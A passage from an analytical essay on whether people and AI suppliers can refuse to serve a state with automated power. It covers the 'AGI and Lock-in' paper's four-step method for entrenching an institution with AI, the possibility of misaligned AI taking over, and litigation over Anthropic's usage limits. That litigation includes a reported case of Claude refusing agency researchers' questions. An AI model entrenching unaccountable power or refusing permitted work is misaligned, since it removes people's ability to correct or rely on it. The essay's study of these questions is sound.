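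Jedlička is right that the scenario needs an account of resistance, but his examples are weaker evidence that resistance would succeed. The British government used troops against the machine-breakers, and he concedes that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived. He also notes that Kulveit and colleagues assume AI-equipped security forces would hold off a revolution, which is the third premise of the refusal argument. While the state still needs people, they can strike and soldiers can refuse to disperse them, but if people wait to resist until the machines are in place, they may have nothing left to withhold. Jedlička accepts that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before a sudden revolt, but he offers no way to predict when one would come.

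### Institutions that could last for millions of years

Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman consider the extreme case in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). They assume artificial general intelligence, or AGI, by which they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They then describe how an institution could use it to keep its original aims:

1. It records the aims in AI minds that can judge new situations, stores many copies in different places, and uses error correction so that copying does not alter them.
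2. It gives AI every job it needs to survive. People have desires of their own, while AI could in principle be built to want only what the institution wants.
3. It guards against drift by starting up fresh copies of the original minds and asking them about important decisions.
4. It watches everyone else closely enough to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival power.

The third step works well against random errors. Suppose each of 11 systems has a 10% chance of having drifted, and they vote. If they drift independently, the chance that most of them have drifted is about one in 3,400. Voting doesn't help if they share a fault. In 1979, warnings at three command posts amounted to only one because the posts relied on the same faulty computer. The paper proposes informing copies in different ways and investigating when they disagree.

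They conclude that such an institution could last for millions of years and perhaps trillions. They claim that this is feasible but don't say it is likely. They point out that some stability could be welcome, for instance if it preserved democracy. Their analysis fills a gap in Holden Karnofsky's argument that this may be the most important century in history. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, he conceded that his discussion of lock-in was hand-wavy.

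History gives reasons to doubt that an obedient army can keep a regime in power indefinitely. Nazi Germany's army was obedient and still lost the war, and the Khmer Rouge fell in 1979 because Vietnam invaded. Founders also die, and new technologies change the balance of power. *AGI and Lock-in* assumes an institution without rivals, either because a large majority of the world's economic and military powers back it or because it has gained uncontested dominance some other way. This answers the objection for such an institution, but a government that automated its army next year would still have foreign rivals. The paper also concedes that nobody yet knows how to make AI reliably pursue the intended aims, but warns that AI with other aims may take over instead.

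### Whether a supplier can refuse

A state with a machine army would still need engineers, chip makers, power companies and foreign allies, and any of them could refuse to help. Their refusal would take effect slowly, because the machines the state already had would keep running for a while. An early test came in 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the United States military use its language model Claude for certain purposes.

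The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used Claude in connection with military operations since 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). In talks over a contract worth up to $200 million, Anthropic insisted that Claude not be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons. The department replied that it must be free to use what it buys for any lawful purpose, and that private vendors should not dictate its operations (Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* sets out both positions). The two exclusions bear on people's ability to refuse orders, because a government could use both technologies to control people with fewer soldiers and officials.

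Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth first proposed to compel Anthropic under the Defense Production Act. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that on 27 February and 3 March, President Trump and Hegseth instead designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and ordered all federal agencies to permanently stop using its products. They also banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, including non-military business.

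Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two laws, and the courts reached opposite results:

| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Must the supplier have a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| View of the risk | No greater than with any other "black box" model | Reasonable to fear that Claude might refuse necessary tasks |
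| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, two to one |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* quotes her saying that the Defense Department was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice" but that the broader penalties were baseless. She noted that Hegseth's plan to force Anthropic to supply the department treated the company as essential, which made little sense if he feared sabotage. She also found that Anthropic had no hidden access to models already running in national security systems.

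The D.C. Circuit's majority did not dispute Anthropic's good intentions. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as writing that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's statement that a possible operation would breach its terms. The Pentagon said lives could depend on a model that might not cooperate. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that Anthropic had since resolved the refusals, and that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the government's version after delivery. The majority thought it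 enough that Anthropic trained the model and could push updates. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she read the law as requiring malice.

The government has a serious argument. A commander needs to know his software will work during an operation, and voters can remove a president but not a company's managers. Thayer (2026) makes this case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling in Anthropic PBC*, writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a critical supplier keeping control over lawful military uses. Davidson and his co-authors would also want a state to worry about a developer that can secretly shape the models its army relies on. But that worry applies to every developer, and independent inspection of models would address it better than a ban on one company that was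 open about its restrictions.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending two days later, and Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

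The two sides describe the restrictions differently. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, telling CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. His description is much broader than the two exclusions in the contract talks.

Anthropic managed to refuse in the sense that it kept its conditions and nobody forced it to supply Claude without them. The company says it lost billions of dollars in business. It also raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the stock market in November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, so a company with many other customers could survive the punishment, though one that sold mainly to the military might not have.

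The military did not lose Claude immediately after Anthropic refused. In March the Pentagon was still using the model to support the bombing of Iran, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. The Pentagon can also buy from someone else, so a single company that refuses can be replaced, much as General Xu was. Only a few companies can build the most capable models, so the government would struggle to replace three or four that refused together. But three or four companies are also easier to pressure than an army of conscripts, and if the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, the others know what can happen to a company that refuses.
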